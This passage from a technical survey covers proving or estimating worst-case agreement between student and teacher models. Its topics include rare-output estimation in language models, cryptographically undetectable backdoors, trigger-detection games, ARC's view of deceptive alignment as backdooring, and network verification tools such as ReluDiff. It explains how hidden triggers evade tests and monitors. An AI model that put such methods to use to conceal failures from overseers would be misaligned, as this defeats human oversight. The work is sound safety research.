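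*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. This makes $c$ finite, but perhaps enormous. If $c$ is a million and developers will accept one catastrophe in a million uses, they need a rate below $10^{-12}$ in testing. Establishing that would take 3 trillion random tests. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that a harmless model could never meet it by accident on a strange input. To be practical, this approach needs a way to estimate such small probabilities with far fewer runs.

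### Estimating failures too rare to sample

*Importance sampling* concentrates the tests where failures are likely and then corrects for having done so. For example, suppose a driving system fails in a tenth of night-time snowstorms, which make up one in 100,000 of all trips. Tests in simulated snowstorms would find a failure about every ten runs. Multiplying the failure rate there by the share of such trips gives an overall rate of one in a million. In general, if $P$ is the ordinary distribution, $G$ the distribution used for testing, and $c_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ runs is:

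$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{G(x_i)}\,c_i$$

This estimate is correct on average as long as $G$ gives some probability to every input that could cause a failure. Choosing $G$ is difficult before anyone has seen many failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, solved this by using earlier versions of the system, which had failed more often during training, to train a predictor $f(x)$ of the chance of failure from each starting condition. They then sampled starting conditions in proportion to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, which would be the most efficient choice if the predictor were exact.

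They tested this on a simulated racing car that had to avoid walls and a simulated human body that had to stay standing. A typical finished body controller fell about once in 110,000 attempts. By the formula for random tests, a 95% chance of seeing even one fall takes about 330,000 attempts, more than the researchers had used to train it. These are the numbers of attempts that each method needed:

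| Task | Random tests | Guided tests |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure of the car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure of the body | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the car's failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the body's failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give medians over five trained systems. In the last two, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. For the body, guided tests made finding a failure about 3,000 times as efficient, but they made estimating the failure rate only 34 times as efficient. One reason is that an adversary needs to find only one kind of failure, whereas an estimator has to sample every kind.

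The method assumes that weaker versions fail in ways related to those of the finished system. If the predictor gives a low score to dangerous starting conditions, the tests will rarely include them, and the estimate will usually be too low. The assumption can be wrong, as tests with a simpler adversary showed. This adversary replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. For one body controller, none of these caused failures any more, but other starting conditions still did. Uesato and colleagues defend guided tests because random testing with the same budget would usually have found no failures.

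Wu and Hilton studied the same problem in three small language models, with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and asked how often the model would choose a particular next token. They measured the true frequencies by running about 4.3 billion inputs for each model and distribution. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

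Two of their methods used importance sampling, with gradients to steer towards inputs that produce the target token. Two others, which they call *activation extrapolation*, did not search for such inputs. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines each input's first part with every other input's second part. With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and QLD counts how many would produce the target.

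Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by QLD, while the simpler extrapolation method barely beat guessing a constant. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it can work where search is infeasible. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a string of 256 bits that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives an estimate of $2^{-256}$ without any search. Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of a bad output. This is essentially ordinary adversarial training if the estimates come from importance sampling, but with extrapolation it could reduce failures that no adversary can produce.

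Many of their estimates were exactly zero, which made their error measure infinite, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. This is a weakness because the true probabilities would be unknown in a real application. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models without this adjustment, using an error measure that stays finite at zero. The importance-sampling methods often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so they estimated zero. QLD avoided zero estimates but tended to estimate too high, most of all for the rarest tokens.

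Parulekar and Liu added a method that reaches a rare event through a series of commoner ones. To estimate a probability of one in a billion, it might find the tenth of activations that come closest to producing the target, explore the region around them, take the closest tenth of those, and repeat. Nine such steps give:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{10}\Big)^9 = 10^{-9}$$

The method explores activations instead of text, guided by a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it was the best method on two of the models and tied with QLD on the third. QLD was better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

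For safety testing, an estimate that is too low is usually the worse mistake, and an estimate of zero is the worst of all. The error measure that Wu and Hilton used reflects this. If $p$ is the true probability and $q$ the estimate, the measure is:

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4, while one ten times too low scores about 6.7. The new method can also produce estimates that are too low, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of the worst to a fitted distribution that gave too little weight to extreme activations.

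Any method that extrapolates from ordinary inputs would have the same weakness when the trigger is rare. In the latent ball example, student P gives dangerous answers when the activation $v$ is above 3, but $v$ is exactly 0 on every prompt without the rare string. A distribution fitted to those prompts would assign almost no probability to values above 3, so the estimate would be close to zero no matter how often users typed the string. These experiments also covered only single tokens from small models, with each input token drawn independently, and long answers from large models are much harder to analyse.

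According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model's complete answers to a given prompt would be harmful, even when such answers are rare. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweight the samples to estimate the unaltered model's rate. This takes far fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the unaltered model, but the result applies only to that prompt.

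*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that the model will produce the bad behaviour for each prompt in a small test set. It then uses extreme value statistics to forecast the highest probability among the many more prompts in deployment. For example, if the highest probability were one in 10 million among 100 prompts and one in a million among 1,000, it would reach one in a thousand among a million prompts if the pattern continued.

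The forecast requires test prompts that resemble those in deployment, and enough of them to show how the extremes behave. The researchers didn't check the statistical fit separately for each forecast or estimate its uncertainty, and they list both as possible improvements. They also suggest tracking the highest probability during deployment so that developers can update the forecast. A prompt containing a secret trigger wouldn't follow the trend among ordinary prompts, so the forecast could miss it.

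### Asking the teacher when plausible models disagree

A student can be used while it is still learning. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a student that asks its teacher for help whenever it is unsure what the teacher would do. Earlier theory, including that of DAgger, assumed that the student could restart the task after a mistake. The paper's theory covers a single run without restarts, in which an early error could change everything that follows.

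The student begins with a list of possible models of the teacher and a prior weight for each. It updates the weights whenever it sees the teacher act. At every step it does the following:

1. Rank the models by weight. Keep those whose weight is at least a small fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of all models ranked as high or higher.
2. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of these plausible models gives it.
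3. Take each action with that lowest probability.
4. With the remaining probability, ask the teacher to choose.

Suppose one plausible model of the teacher gives braking a probability of 0.9 and steering 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The student brakes with probability 0.6, steers with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If a third plausible model gave steering a probability of 0, the student would never steer without asking.

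A short calculation shows why this protects against bad actions. Let $T(a)$ be the probability that the teacher would take action $a$, and $\theta$ the probability that the student asks. If the true model of the teacher is among the plausible ones, the student takes $a$ by itself with probability at most $T(a)$. When it asks, the teacher takes $a$ with probability $T(a)$. The total probability of $a$ is therefore at most

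$$T(a) + \theta\,T(a) = (1+\theta)\,T(a)$$

No action becomes more than twice as likely at any step, and an action the teacher would never take stays impossible. As the student learns, it queries the teacher less often and this factor approaches 1. Over a long run, however, the factors multiply, so the researchers also had to limit how much the student queries the teacher.

They proved that the true model stays among the plausible ones throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. With $|A|$ possible actions, the asking probabilities $\theta_t$ at all steps $t$ satisfy:

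$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

The sum runs over an unlimited future, so a finite limit on it means the student must ask less and less often, though it may never stop completely. The researchers used this to derive their main result, that if an event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the teacher in charge throughout, it is also unlikely with the student in charge, as long as the true model stays plausible. Unlike DAgger's guarantee, this one applies to any event and doesn't assume a limit on the harm it could do.

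In an invented example of the method, the teacher works at a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three fussy clients who leave if the suggestions clearly don't suit them. The student considered about half a million models of the teacher, one of which was exactly right. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of 20 runs.

The proven limits are far weaker than this performance. With the example's numbers, the right-hand side of the formula is about $2\times10^{50}$, although the sum of the cubed probabilities can't exceed the expected number of questions. Even for a single step, the limit on bad events falls below 100% only for events that the teacher would cause with probability less than about $e^{-6\times10^{16}}$, so the simple factor of $1+\theta$ is much more informative there. The theorem proves that such a student can exist, but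 its numbers have no practical use. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ and $w$ disappointing and don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

The most important assumption is that the true teacher is exactly one of the student's models. In principle, the list of models could include every program that runs within a time limit, with lower weights for longer programs. But a teacher that takes 1,000 bits to describe would have a prior weight of about $2^{-1000}$, and $\alpha$ would have to be smaller still, so the limit on asking would exceed $2^{4000}$. Watching the teacher for a while first might raise the true model's weight considerably. Still, nobody could run so many programs, and a practical version with a short list of networks would probably not contain an exact copy of a human teacher. The researchers think a good approximation would plausibly also keep bad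 events unlikely, but they haven't proved it.

Developers also have to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$, and the researchers offer no general method for this. The approach also assumes that the consequences of an action don't depend on whether the student or the teacher chose it, and that the teacher is available whenever the student asks. Relying on the teacher's availability is a problem if developers built the student because the teacher was too slow.

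If every model on the list treats a rare string as irrelevant, the plausible models will agree when it appears, and the student will act without asking. A complete list solves this problem but makes the student ask far more often. In the 40-bit example, with equal weights and $\alpha$ below $2^{-40}$, all the candidate teachers start out plausible. For any new string, one of them answers yes and the rest answer no, so the student always asks. It never gets the special string wrong, but it may ask about roughly a trillion other strings first. A larger $\alpha$ would reduce the number of questions by excluding some candidates, possibly including the true teacher.

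## Failures that no efficient search can find

Real adversaries fall between Angluin's perfect adversary and random testing, because they can search cleverly but only for a limited time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some failures that no adversary of this kind would find. The theorems behind this claim concern *efficient* algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

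### Planted failures that nobody can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But a dishonest company might have planted a failure that gets any application approved after a tiny change, such as a different last digit in the requested amount. The company could then sell this change to applicants.

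Let $h$ be the classifier that honest training would produce. The dishonest company produces another classifier, $\tilde h$, along with a secret key. With the key, it can turn any input into a nearby one that gets the opposite answer. The planted failure is *undetectable* if every efficient test $A$ gives almost the same results on both classifiers:

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

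Here $n$ is the size of the problem, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of $n$. The definition has two versions. With *query access*, the tester can only choose inputs and see the answers, while with *full access* it can also read the network's weights.

The theorem for query access applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on this unproved assumption. If it holds, the company can alter any classifier so that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and the altered version differ. Reading the altered classifier's weights doesn't help anyone find such an input, although it may reveal that something is wrong, as with the RSA-2048 model.

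This limits adversarial training. If the original classifier is the teacher and the altered one is the student, every input is close to one on which the two disagree, but no efficient adversary can find any of these disagreements.

The theorems for full access cover two simple kinds of network, in which the first layer's weights are random and only the output layer is trained. The company tampers only with the random numbers, not with the data or the training procedure. A tester who sees the weights, the data and those random numbers still can't efficiently tell whether the network contains a planted failure. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For the other kind, the proof assumes that nobody can efficiently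 find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

These results also limit what an efficient check of a finished network can certify. Suppose a training procedure always produced networks that no small change to an input could mislead, and a dishonest trainer could plant an undetectable failure in such a network. Some small change to any input would then mislead the altered network, but any efficient check that passed the honest version would almost always pass the altered one too. The argument doesn't rule out a check that also uses evidence from the trainer, such as a proof.

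Goldwasser and colleagues call the full-access result a proof of concept. Developers usually keep training a network after its random start, and the researchers leave open whether the planted failure would survive that training. However, they prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that gradient descent no longer changes it, while keeping its behavior exactly the same. A client who receives a network from an untrusted company therefore can't rely on further training to remove a planted failure.

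### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Developers who can't find a trigger in advance might still recognise it when a user types it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game between an attacker and a defender. Every function in the game answers 0 or 1 and belongs to a known class $\mathcal{F}$:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$.
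2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$. It must differ from $f$ at the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $D$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees a complete description of the function and can draw more inputs from $D$. Guessing wins half the time.

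Defence is possible only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and the defender could not tell which it was.

With unlimited computation, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension* of $\mathcal{F}$. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of weights. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is:

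$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins reliably when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$.

The winning strategy is a form of distillation. The defender trains several students on separate samples of the suspect function's answers and takes a majority vote of their outputs on the given input. If the result differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender concludes that the input is the trigger. The samples must be large enough to teach the students the original function but small enough to miss most of the altered inputs.

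For example, if the VC dimension is one million and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, each sample of about 200 million inputs has at most a 20% chance of including an altered one. With enough students, the defender then wins at least about 98.5% of the time. The strategy works because rare behaviour seldom gets into a training sample. In the 40-bit example, this defender would easily recognise the special string when it arrived, without having to find it in advance.

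The general strategy can take exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, an efficient defender can use that algorithm to train the students. But Christiano and colleagues construct an artificial class that an efficient defender can protect even though no efficient algorithm can learn it.

No efficient defence exists for some classes, such as the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can compute essentially anything a neural network can. The proof assumes one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation*, an efficient way to scramble programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two programs that behave identically once both are scrambled. Under these assumptions, the attacker can change a circuit's answer on the trigger alone, and no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. The defender may already have the trigger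 and the circuit's full description, so this limit is stronger than being unable to find a trigger.

### Checking how an answer was computed

Defence can also be faster than learning for a more natural class, decision trees. A decision tree runs an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the last answer, until it reaches a leaf that gives the result. Christiano and colleagues show that if inputs are uniformly random and the tree isn't too large, the defender only has to count the questions and treat an unusually high number as a sign of the trigger.

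Suppose the original and altered trees each have at most 1,000 leaves and differ on at most one input in $2^{60}$. The original asks $a$ questions about the trigger and the altered tree asks $b$. Any other input with the same answers to all those questions reaches the same two leaves, so the trees differ on that input too. At least a share $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs fit this description, which gives:

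$$2^{-(a+b)} \le 2^{-60} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a+b \ge 60$$

At least one tree must therefore perform 30 or more tests on the trigger. The original is very unlikely to be that tree, because the chance that it performs that many on a random input is at most $1{,}000 \times 2^{-30}$, or about one in a million. A defender who flags a tree when it reaches 30 tests will almost always be right and only has to run the tree once, whereas any learning algorithm would need many examples.

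The researchers call this a *mechanistic* defence because it examines how the function computed its answer. They have few other examples. The defence can't be generalised to all triggers by looking for parts of the system in an unusual state, because some triggers don't produce one. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that differ on a single input, yet on random inputs every gate in the altered formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. A monitor that checked each part of a network separately could miss a trigger like this.

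### What an unsuccessful search can establish

The theorem about query access supports a short argument:

1. If one-way functions exist, some students differ from their teachers on inputs that no efficient adversary can find.
2. An efficient adversary that searches such a student finds no counterexample.
3. The same adversary finds no counterexample in a perfect copy of the teacher.
4. An efficient search that finds nothing therefore can't prove worst-case agreement for every possible student.

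The first step depends on an assumption that most cryptographers accept, and the others follow from it. The conclusion concerns all possible students, so a search can still be useful for a particular one. Developers may have good reason to believe that their student has no such hidden failure, and then a search that finds nothing is evidence about other kinds of failure. The theorems also describe what happens as problems grow, so they don't rule out testing a small student on every possible input.

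The argument only partly applies to relaxed adversaries, because an adversary that reads the weights may be able to describe a failing input with a pseudo-input. But the theorems about full access rule this out for the networks they cover, since a reader of the weights can't efficiently tell that anything is wrong. A sceptical overseer like Hubinger's could still reject such networks, along with the honestly trained ones they resemble.

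### Does the limit apply to honest training?

In all these theorems, someone who holds a secret deliberately plants the failure. Nobody plants one when a student learns by gradient descent from an honest teacher, so the limits matter for that student only if training can produce a similarly well-hidden failure by itself.

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares ordinary training to the attacker who inserts a backdoor. The original function corresponds to a model that cooperates everywhere, and the altered function to a deceptive one. ARC thinks training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuit. It finds looser forms of obfuscation much more plausible, because people still can't understand most of what happens inside trained networks. A failure can therefore escape developers' current tools without being provably hidden.

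If a deceptive model often departed from the cooperative one during training, training would probably remove the deceptive behaviour, so any departures that survive should be rare enough for a defender with unlimited computation to win the game. But the winning strategy relies on a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about its situation. ARC also points out that training new models from scratch could lead to deception again, in which case a vote among them would repeat the fault without revealing it. Faults have been shared in this way by Go programs, where different types of network had the same weakness to cyclic attacks.

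*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives some reassurance about honest training. It proves that nobody can use the labels on training examples to plant a failure triggered by a secret condition if no efficient algorithm could learn that condition from the labelled examples. If a training procedure produces a model that reliably reacts to the condition, the procedure has learned the condition from the examples, so anyone else with as many labelled examples can run it and learn the condition too.

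Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two conditions that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the success rates of the planted failure and of the defender's attempts to reconstruct the condition rose together. When the key made the condition as hard to learn as a standard problem in cryptography, both stayed at chance.

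An honest teacher's labels contain no secret condition, so a failure hidden by cryptography would have to come from somewhere else, such as the student's starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues show that tampering with the random numbers used to set those weights can hide such a failure. Fair random numbers would almost never have the necessary structure, so developers who generate their own can largely rule out this source.

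However, Kaneko's defender must be given examples that trigger the failure. The theorem doesn't cover how to obtain them, or how to detect or remove the failure. In the RSA-2048 model, a single example containing the factors would reveal the whole condition, but no adversary can write one.

Honest training seems unlikely to reproduce the constructions in the theorems, because ordinary training doesn't reward a student for hiding a failure so thoroughly. This is an unproven judgement about what gradient descent tends to do. It also doesn't cover students with simpler triggers that need no secret key, such as Hubinger's example of news from after training. Neither the theorems nor the absence of a planted failure shows how often training produces such students.

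### Correcting a student without finding its failures

Some defences remove failures without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that use known properties of the correct answers, so it doesn't matter how cleverly someone has altered the model. These methods need only query access to the model.

A simple case shows the idea. Suppose the teacher multiplies its input by a fixed number and keeps the remainder after division by a prime $p$. With all additions and subtractions done in the same way, every $x$ and $r$ satisfy:

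$$T(x) = T(x+r) - T(r)$$

To answer a question about $x$, developers pick $r$ at random and compute $S(x+r) - S(r)$ from the student's answers. Each of $x+r$ and $r$ is uniformly random on its own, even if $x$ is a trigger. If the student is wrong on one input in a million, the result is therefore wrong with probability at most two in a million, whatever $x$ is. This method turns good average agreement into a high probability of agreement on each input, without any search for counterexamples.

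According to Christiano and colleagues, the 2024 work gives efficient methods of this kind when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. Few teachers worth distilling give answers that regular. For example, nobody knows a similar equation for a person who answers questions with a model's help.

The 2022 paper offers a method that requires less structure. The method adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers, so two inputs that are very close get nearly the same result. This removes planted failures that depend on small changes to the input, if the correct answers also vary smoothly. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender uses can plant a failure that needs a larger change. More noise would counter this but also make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

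### Recording an explanation during training

Honest developers have an advantage over the defenders in these theorems because they can watch the whole training process. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily recognise the trigger, even in their obfuscated circuit.

Michael Winer of ARC described in 2026 how the organisation hopes to use this advantage. If someone obfuscated a network's weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to record each new structure as training adds it to the weights. An estimator would use this record, which ARC calls *advice*, to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the model to lower that estimate. If the model learned a scientific fact that no human knew, the advice would include it, so a harmful plan based on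 that fact would still raise the estimate.

The estimator must never assume, as random testing does, that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC already has an estimator for simple networks with random weights, which calculates their average output more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because training gives their weights structure that the estimator must account for. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

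The plan also requires that finding explanations not take too much compute. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* starts from the hope that an explanation has no more parameters than the model. Searching for the explanation should then take no longer than searching for the model, and the two searches could run in parallel.

ARC uses the Game of Life to show that this hope is too simple. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in the grid might require a particular pattern of 250 cells. Such a pattern can matter only if it arises often enough while the grid runs, so a search that uses about as much computation as running the grid should also find it. ARC therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. At the time,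 it had neither a strong argument that this holds in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

### Do unlikely properties have explanations?

ARC's plan also depends on the explanations existing. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about *reversible* circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input.

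The circuit $C$ takes $3n$ bits and returns $3n$ bits. Its surprising property, $P(C)$, is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs with this ending, and a random circuit should send each to a matching output with probability of about $2^{-n}$. The chance that none match is roughly:

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

For $n=10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit should map about 1,024 of them to outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that it maps none of them to such outputs is about $10^{-445}$, so a circuit with this property almost certainly has some special structure. One example is a circuit that flips every bit.

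ARC conjectures that there is an efficient checker that accepts at least one reasonably short explanation for each circuit that satisfies $P$, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

Like $P$, worst-case agreement means that no input leads to a certain kind of output. But acceptance by ARC's checker wouldn't certify agreement, because the checker may accept some circuits that do have such an input. If it had to reject every such circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean every true statement of this form has a short proof, which most complexity theorists doubt.

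The conjecture is also compatible with obfuscation, because it implies only that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find it efficiently. The person who scrambled a circuit might easily explain its behaviour, while someone who sees only the scrambled circuit might never find an explanation. This is another reason for ARC to collect explanations during training.

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, and ARC suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) derives a stronger version using an additional assumption. The sceptical note *refuting NCP* suggests the principle should hold for many compressible systems but not in general. ARC says a refutation might make it lose faith in its approach to explaining neural networks.

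Even if the conjecture is true, some failures may have no explanation. Hilton points out that when there are many places to look, some coincidences should occur by chance. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten should occur for no particular reason. Similarly, a student might give wrong answers to a few scattered questions among a trillion without any structure in its weights to account for them. Chance is much less likely to produce a student that skilfully pursues a harmful goal whenever a trigger appears, so the principle gives more reason to expect an explanation for that failure.

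## Proving that two networks agree

A certificate proves that a stated set of inputs contains no counterexample, whereas a search can miss one. Programs called *verifiers* can produce such proofs for small networks. Some verifiers compare two networks, so they can prove worst-case agreement directly.

### Verification as distillation

A verifier needs a *specification*, an exact statement of what the network should do. For most interesting tasks nobody can write one, so Christiano suggested in 2018 that the teacher could be the specification. Developers need the teacher only during training and verification, so it can be far slower than the student.

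A human teacher can't fill this role directly, because a proof requires an exact description of both systems. Developers would first have to train a model of the human, and any mistake in that model would become part of the specification. With amplification, they might have to do this only once. They could combine the trusted model of the human with a trusted student to make a trusted teacher, use that teacher to verify the next student, and so on. Christiano thought the first step might be manageable if developers covered only a small range of questions, used a weaker model, or replaced the human with a simple, explicit core of reasoning.

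Small errors could still build up over the rounds. Suppose each student provably stays within $\varepsilon$ of its own teacher, but amplification doubles any error in the copies it consults. After ten rounds, the student could be up to $1{,}023\,\varepsilon$ away from the result of perfect copying.

A commenter on Christiano's post objected that most verification methods assume unlimited fast access to the specification, whereas Christiano's specification would take a lot of compute to query. Christiano replied that a specification somewhat slower than the model should make verification only somewhat slower. The commenter then suggested that a worst-case guarantee may take orders of magnitude more queries than training, and that the ratio grows in more complex environments. Christiano doubted that this is generally true. If every model is close to one that has the required property, and the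 task itself uses almost all of the model's capacity, verification may add little compute.

His reply works better for acceptability than for full agreement. A model can achieve acceptability by always declining to answer, whereas full agreement is the behaviour that is hard for the student to learn.

The verifiers below analyse the teacher's weights instead of querying it, so the computation they need depends on the teacher's size. Verifying agreement with an amplified teacher still takes a lot of computation, because a teacher that calls the student ten times contains ten copies of the student.

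### Counterexamples and certificates

Every input an adversary tries gives a lower bound on the largest gap between student and teacher, and a certificate gives an upper bound. A short certificate has to handle many inputs together, which loosens the constraints on the adversary, so the certificate can flag gaps that no real input produces.

For example, take two tiny networks whose input $x$ lies between −1 and 1:

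$$T(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x), \qquad S(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(1.9x)$$

ReLU, the *rectified linear unit*, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Both networks therefore output 0 when $x$ is negative, and their outputs differ by $0.1x$ when $x$ is positive. The true difference $T-S$ lies in $[0, 0.1]$.

A verifier that bounds each network separately finds that $T$ lies in $[0,2]$ and $S$ in $[0,1.9]$. If it treats these ranges as unrelated, it can conclude only that $T - S$ lies in $[-1.9, 2]$. A difference of 2 would require the teacher to receive 1 while the student receives 0 or less. The separate bounds in effect let the adversary give the two networks different inputs.

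One remedy is to make the adversary pay for this freedom, an idea from the theory of optimisation that Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, apply to neural networks. In the example, let the teacher receive $a$ and the student $b$, and charge the adversary a price $\lambda$ for each unit by which $a$ exceeds $b$:

$$\max_{a,\,b\,\in[-1,1]}\; \mathrm{ReLU}(2a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1.9b)-\lambda(a-b)$$

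The multiplier term is zero when $a=b$, so the objective still equals $T-S$ at every real input. Its maximum is therefore a valid upper bound on $T-S$ for any multiplier. A multiplier of 0 gives a bound of 2, and a multiplier of 1 gives a bound of 1, which is the tightest bound any single multiplier can give here.

Splitting the input range at zero removes the remaining false alarms. A multiplier of 1.9 gives an upper bound of 0.1 on $T-S$ for inputs between 0 and 1, and a multiplier of 0 gives an upper bound of 0 for inputs between −1 and 0. The split and the two multipliers form a complete certificate that $T-S$ never exceeds 0.1, which anyone can check with a few lines of arithmetic.

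In a deep network, Dvijotham and colleagues set prices for every layer. Let $x_k$ be the activations entering layer $k$, $h_k$ the function that the layer computes, and $c^{\top}x_K+d$ a measure of how far the final output $x_K$ breaks the requirement. The adversary may choose activations that the previous layer wouldn't have produced, but it pays for the mismatch:

$$\zeta(\lambda)=\max_{x}\; c^{\top}x_K+d+\sum_{k}\lambda_k^{\top}\big(x_{k+1}-h_k(x_k)\big)$$

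If $\zeta(\lambda)$ is negative for at least one choice of the multipliers $\lambda$, the network meets the requirement on every input in the set. If no choice makes it negative, the requirement may still hold, because the bound may be too loose.

### Bounding the difference directly

Splitting is easy with one input, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and halving the range of each would produce $2^{784}$ pieces. A verifier for networks with this many inputs needs tight bounds before it starts splitting.

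*Differential verification* gets tighter bounds by tracking the difference between the two networks from the first layer onwards. In the example, the inputs to the two ReLUs differ by $0.1x$, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so a single pass bounds the output difference to $[-0.1, 0.1]$. Splitting at zero gives the exact range, $[0, 0.1]$.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, applied this idea to networks with the same layout but different weights. Suppose a neuron has the value $v_T$ in the teacher and $v_S$ in the student, and its connection to the next layer has weight $w_T$ in the teacher and $w_S$ in the student. Then:

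$$w_S v_S - w_T v_T = w_S\,(v_S-v_T) + (w_S-w_T)\,v_T$$

The first term on the right carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference that this layer's weights introduce. For an exact copy, both terms are zero at every layer, so ReluDiff proves agreement in less than a second. Two leading verifiers for single networks couldn't prove that a network agrees with itself. One ran for hours without an answer, and the other uses bounds that are too loose to ever prove it.

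Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 teachers, making each student by storing the teacher's weights as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Forty-five of the teachers are aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. For one set of input ranges, ReluDiff verified 42 of these pairs in 47 seconds, while ReluVal, a single-network verifier, verified 34 in more than six hours.

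The other four teachers recognise digits or human activities and have hundreds of inputs. For these, the researchers took 100 test examples per network and let every input change slightly, by up to 3 of 255 grey levels for each pixel of a digit. Each problem had a limit of 30 minutes:

| Task | Hidden neurons | Proved by ReluDiff | Proved by best other tool | ReluDiff's total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
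| Digits | 300 | 100 of 100 | 47 of 100 | 29 seconds |
| Digits | 1,024 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 78 seconds |
| Digits | 4,096 | 22 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 39 hours |
| Human activities | 500 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 29 seconds |

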